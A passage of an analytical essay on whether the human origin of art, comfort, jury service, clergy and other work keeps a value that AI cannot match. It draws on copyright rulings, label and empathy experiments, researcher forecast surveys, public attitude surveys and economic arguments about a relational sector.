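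In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court agreed in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author "in the first instance". The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The human authorship requirement therefore stands, though the Court could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*). The appeals court's ruling concerns art without meaningful human contribution, according to Greenberg and Ganir (2026) in *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?*, so it doesn't bar every artist who uses AI as a tool from copyright protection.

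This rule concerns who can own rights in a picture, so the Copyright Office would have had the same reason to refuse Thaler however good his machine's picture was. The rule may still affect prices, because anyone may copy a picture that has no copyright, and bidders already suspect that AI work is easy to reproduce. But the effect on expensive originals is probably small. The law professor Amy Adler (2023) argues in the *New York University Law Review* that the art market long ago stopped relying on copyright to create value. She thinks it relies instead on a "norm of authenticity", which she calls artificial, often arbitrary and a shared fiction.

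### A fact about the task or about the audience

If Adler is right, the origin premium comes from the audience. The label experiments support this, because the text in Raj, Berg and Seamans's studies was the same under either label, so the lower ratings under the AI label cannot reflect a difference in the writing. Raj makes this point in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, adding that the study does not address how good AI writing is. It also fits Adler's view that the AI judges favoured human work although they are not human. Haverals and Martin suggest that they learned this bias from people during training.

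Dutton's followers can answer that the audience is responding to something real. A motorcycle covers 26 miles faster than any runner, but nobody thinks it has won a marathon, because the task was to run. If the task in art is to achieve something with human powers, an "AI" label gives the audience relevant information, and a lower rating may be a fair response to it.

This defence works, but it makes achievement a strange measure of ability. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. Typical estimates were 148 minutes for the human author and 6 for the AI, for the same 200 words, and people who guessed longer times enjoyed the stories more. The guesses may have influenced the enjoyment, or the other way round. But if effort earns credit, a system that could write a great novel in a second would get less credit for it than a weaker system that took a month.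 It would get less because it was more capable, so the lower credit would hardly be evidence against its being superintelligent.

As with the eyewitness, how the task is described matters. If the task is to paint the most moving picture, origin affects only how the audience receives the result, so a blind comparison is the right test. AI already wins some blind comparisons. If the task is to produce a picture that people would rather own, the premium for human work counts, but an AI can overcome it with good enough work when the rival is an unknown human. If the task is to paint an original Banksy, only Banksy can ever do it, however much anyone else improves, and the same is true for every other artist with a following.

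### Habit and false labels

The premium may fade as people get used to AI art, and the early evidence doesn't settle whether it will. In March 2023 Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, reported that disclosing AI's role had no meaningful effect on ratings. They found clearer penalties in later experiments. The *Online Appendix* to their full study suggests that people may have begun to mark AI down once the novelty of ChatGPT wore off, although the researchers had also switched from abstract poems to stories and to a better model. Familiarity seems, if anything, to have strengthened the penalty at first. But the experiments ended in June 2024, after only fifteen months, and provide little evidence about people who grow up with AI art.

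Part of the premium may also come from moral objections to AI art. In experiments that Scientific American describes, learning how AI art is made led people to see it as less morally acceptable but no less beautiful. If companies paid artists for the work they train models on, that might satisfy people who object to its use without permission, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to own something that another person touched.

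Older markets give a better idea of how long such preferences can last. Factories have made furniture and pottery for generations, yet people still value handmade pieces more highly. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu attribute this to the maker having expressed something in the material itself, which would also explain the premium on originals. Natural diamonds sell for much more than laboratory diamonds with the same chemical structure, so a premium on origin can survive even when neither object is handmade and only an instrument can tell them apart.

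These examples are good evidence that some people will keep paying for human work, but weaker evidence that most people will. Handmade chairs still sell at a premium, yet nearly everyone sits on factory-made ones, and Imas observes that buyers of an ordinary table or phone don't care who made it. Illustrations for a company newsletter might likewise become mostly machine-made, while gallery portraits are still made by people.

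So far, galleries have seen little demand for AI art. In a survey reported by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), only 15% of galleries had collectors ask about it, and those who asked often did not buy. Christie's held an auction of AI art in early 2025, after about 6,500 people signed an open letter against it. But the sale featured human artists who work with computers, such as Harold Cohen, so buyers could still pay for work by a known artist.

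In publishing, writers are trying to show readers that their books are human work. Authors can use the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* to certify that a human wrote a book's text, and in November 2026 the Writers' Union of Canada opened a similar scheme to its almost 3,000 members. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that the Canadian label permits AI for research and outlining. A separate scheme, Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, works through publishers. These labels show that writers expect readers to care, but showing that readers pay more would require sales figures.

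The labels also need to be true. Degen (2026), who helped launch the Canadian scheme, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that one of the first questions was how the union would check them. Degen thinks critics ask too much by demanding absolute proof. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and chose instead to require disclosure in authors' contracts. In music, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) argues that such claims will remain marketing until there is a neutral standard and distributors enforce disclosure.

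Suppose readers would pay £2 more for a novel if they were sure a person had written it, but one in four novels labelled as human-written is not. The label is then worth about £1.50 to them even when it is true, so honest authors lose 50p a copy. That loss grows as the share of false labels rises. De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion*, treats this as a threat to the art market as a whole.

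False labels would thus make people pay less for human work, even though they would still want it. A buyer who wants a novel by a person does not get one when a seller passes off an AI's novel as a person's, just as Van Meegeren's buyer did not get a Vermeer. Collectors still pay for originals after centuries of forgery, but they can afford to hire specialists and check records of past sales, which few people would do for a £10 novel.

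## Speaking and comforting from lived experience

A grieving parent may want comfort from someone who has also lost a child. *You are not alone* describes a programme that trains bereaved parents to mentor others whose child has died of cancer. From January 2014 to February 2020, 39 mentors recorded 1,368 encounters with 150 newly bereaved parents, or about nine per parent. Only seven encounters raised concerns serious enough to need professional support. These figures show that parents used the programme but don't measure how much it helped them.

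A father in such a programme, whose daughter died of leukaemia five years ago, might telephone a mother whose son died in March. He knows a fair amount about grief, he knows what losing a child is like, and he has lost one himself. An AI could easily know more about grief than he does, and philosophers disagree about whether it could know what his loss is like. But it has not lost a child, and no improvement in its abilities would change that.

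### Knowing about grief and knowing what it is like

The mother may need to know how to explain the death to a four-year-old, when to worry about her own sleeplessness, or what to tell her employer. The father can tell her what he did. An AI that has read the research and thousands of memoirs can draw on far more cases than his own, so it could give her much better advice on these questions.

Knowing what grief is like seems different. Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* argued that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. A zoologist could learn everything about how bats navigate by echo without learning how it feels to the bat, because an objective description leaves out the bat's point of view. Nagel, a philosopher, thought we can take up another's point of view only if we are similar enough to them. The father is much more like the mother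 than a bat is, and probably more like her than an AI is.

Frank Jackson made the point more precisely in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns something new, which is what seeing red is like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that not all facts are physical, though he later gave up this conclusion. An AI that had read everything about bereavement would be in Mary's position before she left the room, as would a young doctor who had read the same books and never lost anyone.

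Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it, and recognise it when she sees it again. On this view, knowing what red is like resembles knowing how to ride a bicycle more than knowing the capital of Peru.

If they are right, we can ask how well an AI does what the father's ability lets him do. Perhaps he can tell from a pause on the phone that the mother has been sitting in her son's bedroom. An AI might learn to recognise the same pause from recordings of other calls, even if it could not imagine being in that room. Lewis accepted that someone might gain such an ability without the experience, for example through brain surgery, although in practice experience is the best teacher. But if Jackson's original argument is right, the father knows a fact that the AI does not, even if it never helps him comfort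 anyone.

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests that the loss also separates him from most other people. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes what you care about. Her main example is having a first child. People deciding whether to have one cannot work out what parenthood will be like for them by imagining it or by listening to other parents. Losing a child seems to fit the definition too. This gives the father an advantage over parents whose children are alive, and over any AI, but what he can offer is limited because he learned what his own grief was like, and the mother's may be different.

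Anthropologists disagree about how much lived experience matters for understanding other people. *A Sorrow Shared is a Sorrow Halved* recounts that Renato Rosaldo could grasp the grief and rage of the people he studied only after his wife died in an accident. Others think a researcher can understand alcoholism, for example, without having been an alcoholic, by reconstructing the experience or regularly taking part in the other person's world. An AI can attempt the reconstruction, but it is less clear what taking part would mean for it.

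### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's answer

The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised this sort of objection to machine intelligence in a 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He did not believe any mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse". He thought a machine that merely signalled grief would be easy to make and would prove nothing. Presumably he would have been equally unimpressed by a chatbot that told the mother it was sorry.

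Alan Turing answered Jefferson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that if we can be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine and feeling ourselves think, the same is true of other people. Rather than argue about this endlessly, we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. Turing suggested judging the sonnet-writer as an examiner judges a student in an oral exam. The examiner might ask why the poet compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the poet might reply that "a spring day" would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up answers like these, Jefferson would stop calling it an easy contrivance. He admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think we had to solve the mystery before judging whether a machine thinks.

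Turing's exam is a good test of whether the father understands grief, but a well-prepared impostor who had never lost a daughter could also pass it. The programme can check whether he had a daughter and whether she died, for instance by looking for a death certificate, although nobody can inspect another person's mind to check that they feel anything.

So even a conscious AI, which would satisfy much of Jefferson's demand, would not be a bereaved parent. If it felt something like sorrow when a person it had talked to for years stopped writing, it could sincerely tell the mother that it knew something about loss, much as a childless friend who had buried both parents could. But it wouldn't have raised a son and lost him. A perfect copy of the father's memories might let it know exactly what his loss was like, but it still wouldn't have lost a daughter of its own.

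### Comfort with and without an AI label

Most experiments on AI and empathy deal with milder troubles than the death of a child, and the human comforters are usually strangers. But the experiments show how much good wording can comfort people, even with no human experience behind it.

In an early experiment, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024, *AI can help people feel heard*) asked people to describe a difficult situation, then showed them a reply from a person or from the chatbot Bing Chat. They mislabelled some replies to separate the effect of who wrote them from the effect of who readers thought wrote them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI and human replies did equally well when labelled correctly, so the effect of the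 AI label roughly cancelled the advantage of the AI's wording.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how the supposed author alone affects people's ratings of a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People rated the replies attributed to humans as more empathic and supportive, but gave them lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped write them. In the first study, with 725 people, the gap between the two groups was 0.34 standard deviations. This means that a random person who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study with a different AI model and 272 people, and found a gap of 0.47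 standard deviations.

In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the penalty fell mainly on replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Zhao likewise found that the label clearly lowered ratings of shared feeling and concern, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. People seem fairly willing to believe that an AI understands their situation, but much less willing to believe that it feels anything about it.

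In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4. All were written to sound human, and the researchers kept those that earlier readers had found most human. New readers then rated, among other things, whether the author seemed to have felt similar emotions or been in similar situations.

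Answers to that question did not differ significantly between text written by a person and text written by GPT-4 in either experiment, so readers couldn't tell from the words alone whether the author had ever been through a break-up. The label made a difference only in the second experiment, where 500 readers gave an average of 3.41 out of 5 to advice labelled as human and 3.08 to advice labelled as AI. It had no clear effect on the 641 readers in the first experiment, perhaps because it was too easy to miss. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants from that experiment because they could not correctly recall their instructions. Readers also judged GPT-4's advice better overall, whichever label it carried.

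Labeling replies as human or AI matters less if people can choose who comforts them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose a human or an AI before each reply and always got the one they chose. In the first three studies, they imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives.

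| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices that went to a human | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 195 | Crisis responders and others chosen for quality | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The first row shows the AI's lead in overall quality, and the other rows show its lead in how heard people felt. People usually preferred a human but then liked the AI's replies better. The AI's lead was much smaller against carefully chosen human writers, so the larger gaps are partly due to how ordinary the other human replies were. However, AI also beat experts by a wide margin in *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of replies to people facing verbal harassment. Its replies scored 5.43 for making people feel heard, compared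 with 4.15 for human experts and 4.39 for people with no expertise.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI about an emotional experience, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one. Most chose the AI, possibly because they expected a human stranger to judge them. After a five-minute text conversation, among those who had wanted an AI, people who got one rated their listener much higher than people who got a human did. Among those who had wanted a human, the AI and the human scored about the same, except that people were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. Another AI model rated the AI's replies as no less empathic when people hadn't chosen it, so the difference probably came from how people received them.

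Even the people who had asked for a human did not find the human better, and they reported less emotional support from the stranger than they had expected. Everyone who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

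The 76.5% figure is relevant to the bereaved mother because the study's question did not specify a stranger, so people may have had a friend, a partner or a therapist in mind. None of these experiments compared an AI with someone who had suffered the same loss, so an AI that comforts people better than a random stranger might still comfort her less well than the father would.

### Whether shared experience improves the results

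Trials of peer support, in which people who have experienced a problem help others who have it, can test whether lived experience makes someone better at helping. Peers generally do about as well as professionals. In *Comparing the effectiveness of master's-level clinicians and peer supports*, parents in addiction treatment became equally responsive to their children whether a peer or a clinician with a master's degree delivered their parenting programme. *A systematic review of the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of peer education*, which covered prisons, found that fellow prisoners were as effective as professionals at teaching HIV prevention. Prisoners still preferred their peers, partly for the empathy that came from lived experience.

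One large trial found an early advantage for peers over community health workers. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) followed 980 women in rural Pakistan who were depressed during pregnancy. Health workers gave one group an established talking therapy. Local mothers supported the other group while an app taught the therapy through animated characters. Three months after the birth, 92.3% of the women with peers had recovered, compared with 83.5% of those with health workers. By six months, the figures were 92.0% and 89.7%, which were too close to show a real difference.

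The peers' early lead should not be credited to lived experience. The peers were mothers but had not necessarily been depressed, many of the health workers were probably mothers too, and only the peers had the app. If anything, the trial shows how well a person and a machine can divide the work, with the app supplying expertise and the peer company.

Elsewhere the benefits of peer support are small or uncertain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials of peer support* (2014) found little evidence that peer support reduced symptoms in people with severe mental illness, though it may have increased their hope and sense of control. The newer *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* found that online peer support improved social functioning by 0.18 standard deviations, and that the gain was about the same with or without professionals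 working alongside the peers.

The evidence from peer support for people with cancer is less encouraging for the father's telephone calls. *A systematic review of peer support interventions to improve psychosocial functioning* identified the eight most successful programmes, and health professionals ran five of them. Of nine programmes with no significant effect, four consisted of one-to-one telephone calls from people with lived experience. But the programmes also differed in many other ways, including whether people met in groups.

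A tie between peers and professionals is hard to interpret. Peers usually have much less training, so their experience may be making up for it. Or neither training nor experience may matter much, if most of the benefit comes from having someone kind to talk to. To find out, researchers would have to give the same training to counsellors who had lost a child and counsellors who hadn't. They could also ask half of the bereaved counsellors not to mention their loss. If that half did no better than the counsellors who hadn't lost a child, experience would not have made them more skilful, and any advantage the other half had would come from parents knowing about their loss.

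A small experiment with new mothers is tentative evidence for that result. Psychologists showed videos of 20 new mothers to 60 women. A third of the women had never had children, a third were pregnant for the first time and a third had just given birth. Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' expressed more concern, and the mothers felt more empathy from them. But they were no better at working out what the mothers had been feeling, and the women who had just given birth tended to project their own experiences onto them. People who have come through a hardship sometimes even judge those still in it more harshly, as their own memories of distress fade.

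The father might similarly make the mother feel understood without understanding her any better than a good listener would. That would still matter a great deal to her, but it would not give him much of a cognitive advantage over an AI.

### A fact about the speaker

If the mother found out after a year of calls that the father never had a daughter, she would probably feel betrayed, even though he had read a lot about grief, wanted to help, and gave good advice. She might also stop believing true things he had told her. Yet he would have said the same things on the telephone if his story had been real. Like Van Meegeren's buyer, she would have lost something she could not have detected in what she received.

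The impostor is human, conscious and skilled, but he still lacks what she wanted because he has never lost a daughter. Losing a daughter is not something a person can do well or badly, so it is odd to call it a cognitive task. His tasks are what he does on the telephone, such as listening, explaining and finding the right words, and an AI can compete at all of them.

One could include the fact in the task's description, as in *comforting a parent as someone who has lost a child*. As with the eyewitness, that description would exclude not only machines but most people, including many excellent grief counsellors. Describing tasks this way would also create a separate comforting task for every hardship, from surviving a shipwreck to leaving a cult.

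The case for the father is most like the case for the eyewitness when his past gives her evidence. If she asks whether anyone can survive this, he can say that he did, and she can see that he is alive five years later and able to talk about it. An AI can tell her about hundreds of parents who recovered, which is better evidence about her own chances than one man's survival, but she may still find him easier to believe.

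A better defence of the father is that the mother may reasonably want sincerity and sacrifice, even if an AI could know and do everything he can. When he says he is sorry, she wants him to be sorry, and better wording can make an AI sound sorrier without making its sorrow real. She also wants him to give something up by calling. He spends an hour on her that he could have spent on something else, and talking about her son may bring back his daughter's last weeks. An AI that can hold a million conversations at once gives up nothing by holding one more.

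Wenger and colleagues tested part of this argument, which holds that human empathy is valuable partly because the effort it takes shows recipients that they matter. People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, and in two of the four studies this link was stronger for human replies than for the AI's. But in all four, people thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging the AI as if it were a person, or not thinking about how little effort a reply takes an AI. If so, some of the comfort they took from the AI's effort came from a mistaken belief about that effort.

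Defenders of AI empathy answer that the recipient's feelings matter more than the comforter's. If the mother feels cared for at three in the morning, when no mentor is awake, it may not help her to hear that the care isn't real. That is a good reason to offer her an AI, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the impostor, who also made her feel cared for. She wanted a certain relationship with a real person, and feeling that she had one was not enough. Some people would also refuse an AI counsellor on moral grounds, however well it worked.

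Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people come to assume AI wrote every message, they may stop seeing any message as sincere, even when it is. An unusually graceful letter from a bereaved father might then do less good than a clumsy one. A phone call or a visit would be harder to doubt, at least for now.

An AI with feelings might one day comfort the mother sincerely, and if its time were scarce, it might give up something to do so. It still could not speak from experience of a loss like hers. She would have good reason to prefer the father, even if he were tongue-tied, wrong about the research and bad at guessing what she felt, because his daughter had died.

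## Jurors, clergy and carers: work people want done by people

The mother's preference for the bereaved father is private, but whole societies also want people to do certain kinds of work. Surveys of AI researchers use the juror as their example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports when 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected AI to reach various milestones. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

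Like Good's definition, "every task" allows no exceptions, so the survey included the instruction to "[i]gnore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The only example was "being accepted as a jury member". Respondents were also told to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

The instruction removes only some aspects of a task. A juror listens to days of evidence, notices when two witnesses contradict each other, argues with the other jurors and votes. A machine would still have to do all of this better than a person, but it would not need a court to accept it as a juror. Similarly, a machine priest would not need to be ordained, but it would have to write better sermons and remember more of its parishioners' troubles than a human priest does.

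It is less clear what the instruction excludes from nursing. One respondent might set aside only the patient's wish for a human nurse, and another most of what a nurse does at the bedside. Respondents had only one example to go on, so they probably excluded different parts of the job.

The instruction doesn't address human-ceiling tasks. A machine can copy one figure from an invoice more cheaply than a clerk can, but not better, so if the definition is read literally, nothing could ever count as high-level machine intelligence. The respondents evidently did not read it that way, since their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

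### The gap between tasks and jobs

Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same instruction about jurors. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
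|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that beat human workers at every task would also beat them at every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why it is later.

The questions differed in ways that may have affected the answers. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Answers in this survey were also sensitive to wording. People who had to name the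 year with a 50% chance of automating every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who had to give the chance for particular years implied 34 years.

In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, despite instructions to disregard adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of predictions about AGI, makes this mistake when it describes the estimate for occupations as requiring "economic deployment".

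The late date for occupations is weak evidence that work valued for its human origin will hold out for long. Respondents may also have given that date because they were thinking of priests and nannies, whom people might never want to replace. But when they named an occupation likely to be among the last to go, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare practice (56). Some of the healthcare answers may reflect a wish for human doctors, but the category that includes clergy was not in the top five.

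Respondents were split on occupations, and 2116 was not a date that most of them believed in. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that for both 2080 and 2100, one large group thought full automation would almost certainly be feasible by then, while another gave it almost no chance. Adamczewski combined the answers to the questions on tasks and occupations and got a 50% chance by 2073. The analysis also found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, so most readers see only the earlier forecast.

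These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but AI solved one in less than three years.

In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) wrote that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts, the group behind it, had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports on a more recent survey of AI researchers, but its main finding is about policy. More than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

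The closest recent evidence concerns people's own jobs. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that more than half the staff at the AI company Anthropic think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they may overrate what they are building. Their answers contrast with those from 2023, when AI researchers most often picked computing and mathematics as the work that would take longest to automate.

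### What Americans would keep for people

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure the advantage of being human, which Grace and colleagues had asked researchers to set aside. Their October 2025 working paper surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an AI that does the job better than people and costs less, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

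For 30% of the 940 occupations, a majority supported automation with AI as it was. When the AI was described as better and cheaper, that share rose to 58%, or about 545 occupations. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and fades as AI improves. But about 12%, or some 113, remained off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. For the remaining 30% or so, people did not find automation repugnant, but a majority still did not support it.

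Friis and Riley measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. A blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), lists occupations from each end of the scale.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
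| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Jury service is not an occupation, but the judges and hearing officers in the fourth row do something similar, so it seems to have been a good example to use in the surveys of AI researchers. The other most repugnant cases are varied, since a toddler, a couple in trouble and a football crowd want very different things from the people they depend on.

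The second round of ratings asked people to suppose that AI was already better at the job, so those who still objected were objecting to the use of a machine that outperforms humans. The 12% is therefore not a list of things AI will never do better than people. Someone can believe that an AI would give wiser marriage advice than any therapist and still think it wrong to use one as a therapist. That objection doesn't prevent AI from meeting a definition that concerns ability.

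The percentages are also shares of occupations, not of workers or tasks. Childcare workers and administrative law judges each count once, though there are far more childcare workers. Each occupation also contains many tasks, and people may want a human for only some of them. Parishioners would be horrified if a priest sent a machine to a deathbed, but they probably wouldn't mind if one drew up the flower arrangers' rota.

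The score for each occupation is rough, because the study's 23,570 ratings come to only about 25 per occupation. If half of the public supported automating some job, a random sample of 25 people could easily show support anywhere from 30% to 70%. These errors partly cancel out across 940 occupations, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single job's place in it.

A bigger problem is that people give up nothing by objecting to a machine in a survey. A parent can call a machine nanny repugnant without having to pay for a human one or find one for a night shift. In the studies of comfort described earlier, most people chose a human to reply to them and then gave the AI's replies higher ratings. Attitudes like these can show what people would vote for, or what would embarrass a company, better than what people will buy. They matter for law because a public that finds machine judges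 repugnant may well elect legislators who ban them.

It is also hard to imagine an AI that is better than people at looking after children. Some respondents may still have pictured a clumsy machine, whatever they were told to suppose. Their answers would then seem to be objections of principle when they were worries about performance.

Familiarity may also affect the answers. Few people object to automating switchboard operators, but machines took over most of that work long ago, so people are already used to it. If the survey had been run in 1920, people might have thought it improper for a machine to connect their calls. Some of today's repugnance could fade in the same way, though a single survey cannot show how much.

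### Human-only contests

Athletes are an odd case, since a robot sprinter would not harm the spectators but would not be what they came to see. Chess gives the clearest evidence of what happens to such a contest once machines are better than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs are now far stronger than any human player.

Chess players use the Elo system to compare strength. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points a game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. If a program is 700 points stronger than the world champion, the champion can expect about 0.017 points a game, or three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games. The best human chess players therefore left much room for improvement, which programs have used, unlike the best players of tic-tac-toe or of checkers in Tinsley's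 day.

People still hold human chess championships and follow them closely. Players may not consult a program during a game, and one who uses a hidden earpiece to get a computer's moves is thrown out, even though they play better chess that way. The audience wants to see what a person can work out under pressure, including the mistakes.

This is better evidence than a survey, because people have kept spending time and money on human chess in the almost thirty years since Kasparov's defeat, even though a program on a spectator's phone could now beat both players. It suggests that demand for human performance can survive when machines are clearly better. But it is weak evidence of how much work such contests could provide, since many people play chess and only a small number earn a living by playing it.

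Human-only contests are also easy to invent. People compete at mental arithmetic, which calculators do instantly, and someone could start a league for filing invoices by hand. An AI could never win these titles because the organisers would not let it enter. If each title counts as a cognitive task, anyone can add to the list of exceptions by starting a new contest. It seems much more sensible to say that the task is chess, at which AI has won, and that the title is a prize for the best human player.

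### How the relational sector could grow

Few people make a living from chess, but some economists think a large share of the workforce could end up in work that is valued because humans do it. Alex Imas, who holds posts at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this work the relational sector. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and waiters as well as artists.

Imas argues that if machines make ordinary goods much more cheaply, people become richer in real terms, because the same income buys more. They eventually have enough bread and shirts, and spend a larger share of their money on other things. Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for something grows when income grows by 1%. Goods and services with an elasticity above 1 take a growing share of spending as incomes rise. Imas thinks human services have an especially high income elasticity, so spending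 moves towards them. Replacing their providers with machines would remove part of what the customer is paying for, so these services also become more expensive compared with everything else. This raises their share of spending further.

A household might spend £80 a week on goods and £20 on services from people. If machines come to make the goods and their price falls by three-quarters, the household can buy the same goods for £20 and has £60 left over. If it spends half of that on more goods and half on services, it spends £50 on each. Services then take up 50% of its budget instead of 20%, even though it also buys two and a half times as many goods as before.

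But a larger share of spending doesn't necessarily mean much more work. If the price of services doubled over the same period, the household's £50 would buy only a quarter more services than its £20 did before.

Farming went through something like this. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are, although Americans eat more. According to Imas, Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in a 2021 paper that over 75% of the movement between sectors came from people getting richer and wanting different things, and about a quarter came from changes in relative prices.

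Household budgets support the same conclusion. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer, another economist, found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labour to produce.

This is good evidence that richer people buy more services, but much weaker evidence that they buy them *because* a person provides them. Throughout the period Comin and colleagues studied, a family that wanted a lesson or a restaurant meal had to pay people, because no machine could teach or wait tables. The family might have been just as happy with a machine that did the job equally well. Imas acknowledges that technical limits kept services from being automated in the past, and advanced AI would remove those limits.

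The Starbucks example that opens Imas's essay has a similar weakness. The company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups had persuaded customers to stay, but only the notes clearly require a person.

Imas expects human services to be different because much of what people want is comparative. They want what others want, and want it more if others cannot have it, so they never get enough. In the bidding study described earlier, being the only copy added more to the value of a human-made print than to that of an AI-made one. But this desire applies to anything scarce, including a house on the beach, whoever built it. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also take a large share of income.

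In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, Imas said that the data needed to settle the matter do not exist. A researcher would have to offer customers the same service with and without a person and measure how much more they would pay for the person. In Imas's example, a doctor's job would be in the relational sector if patients would pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a human, even if machines did all the other work.

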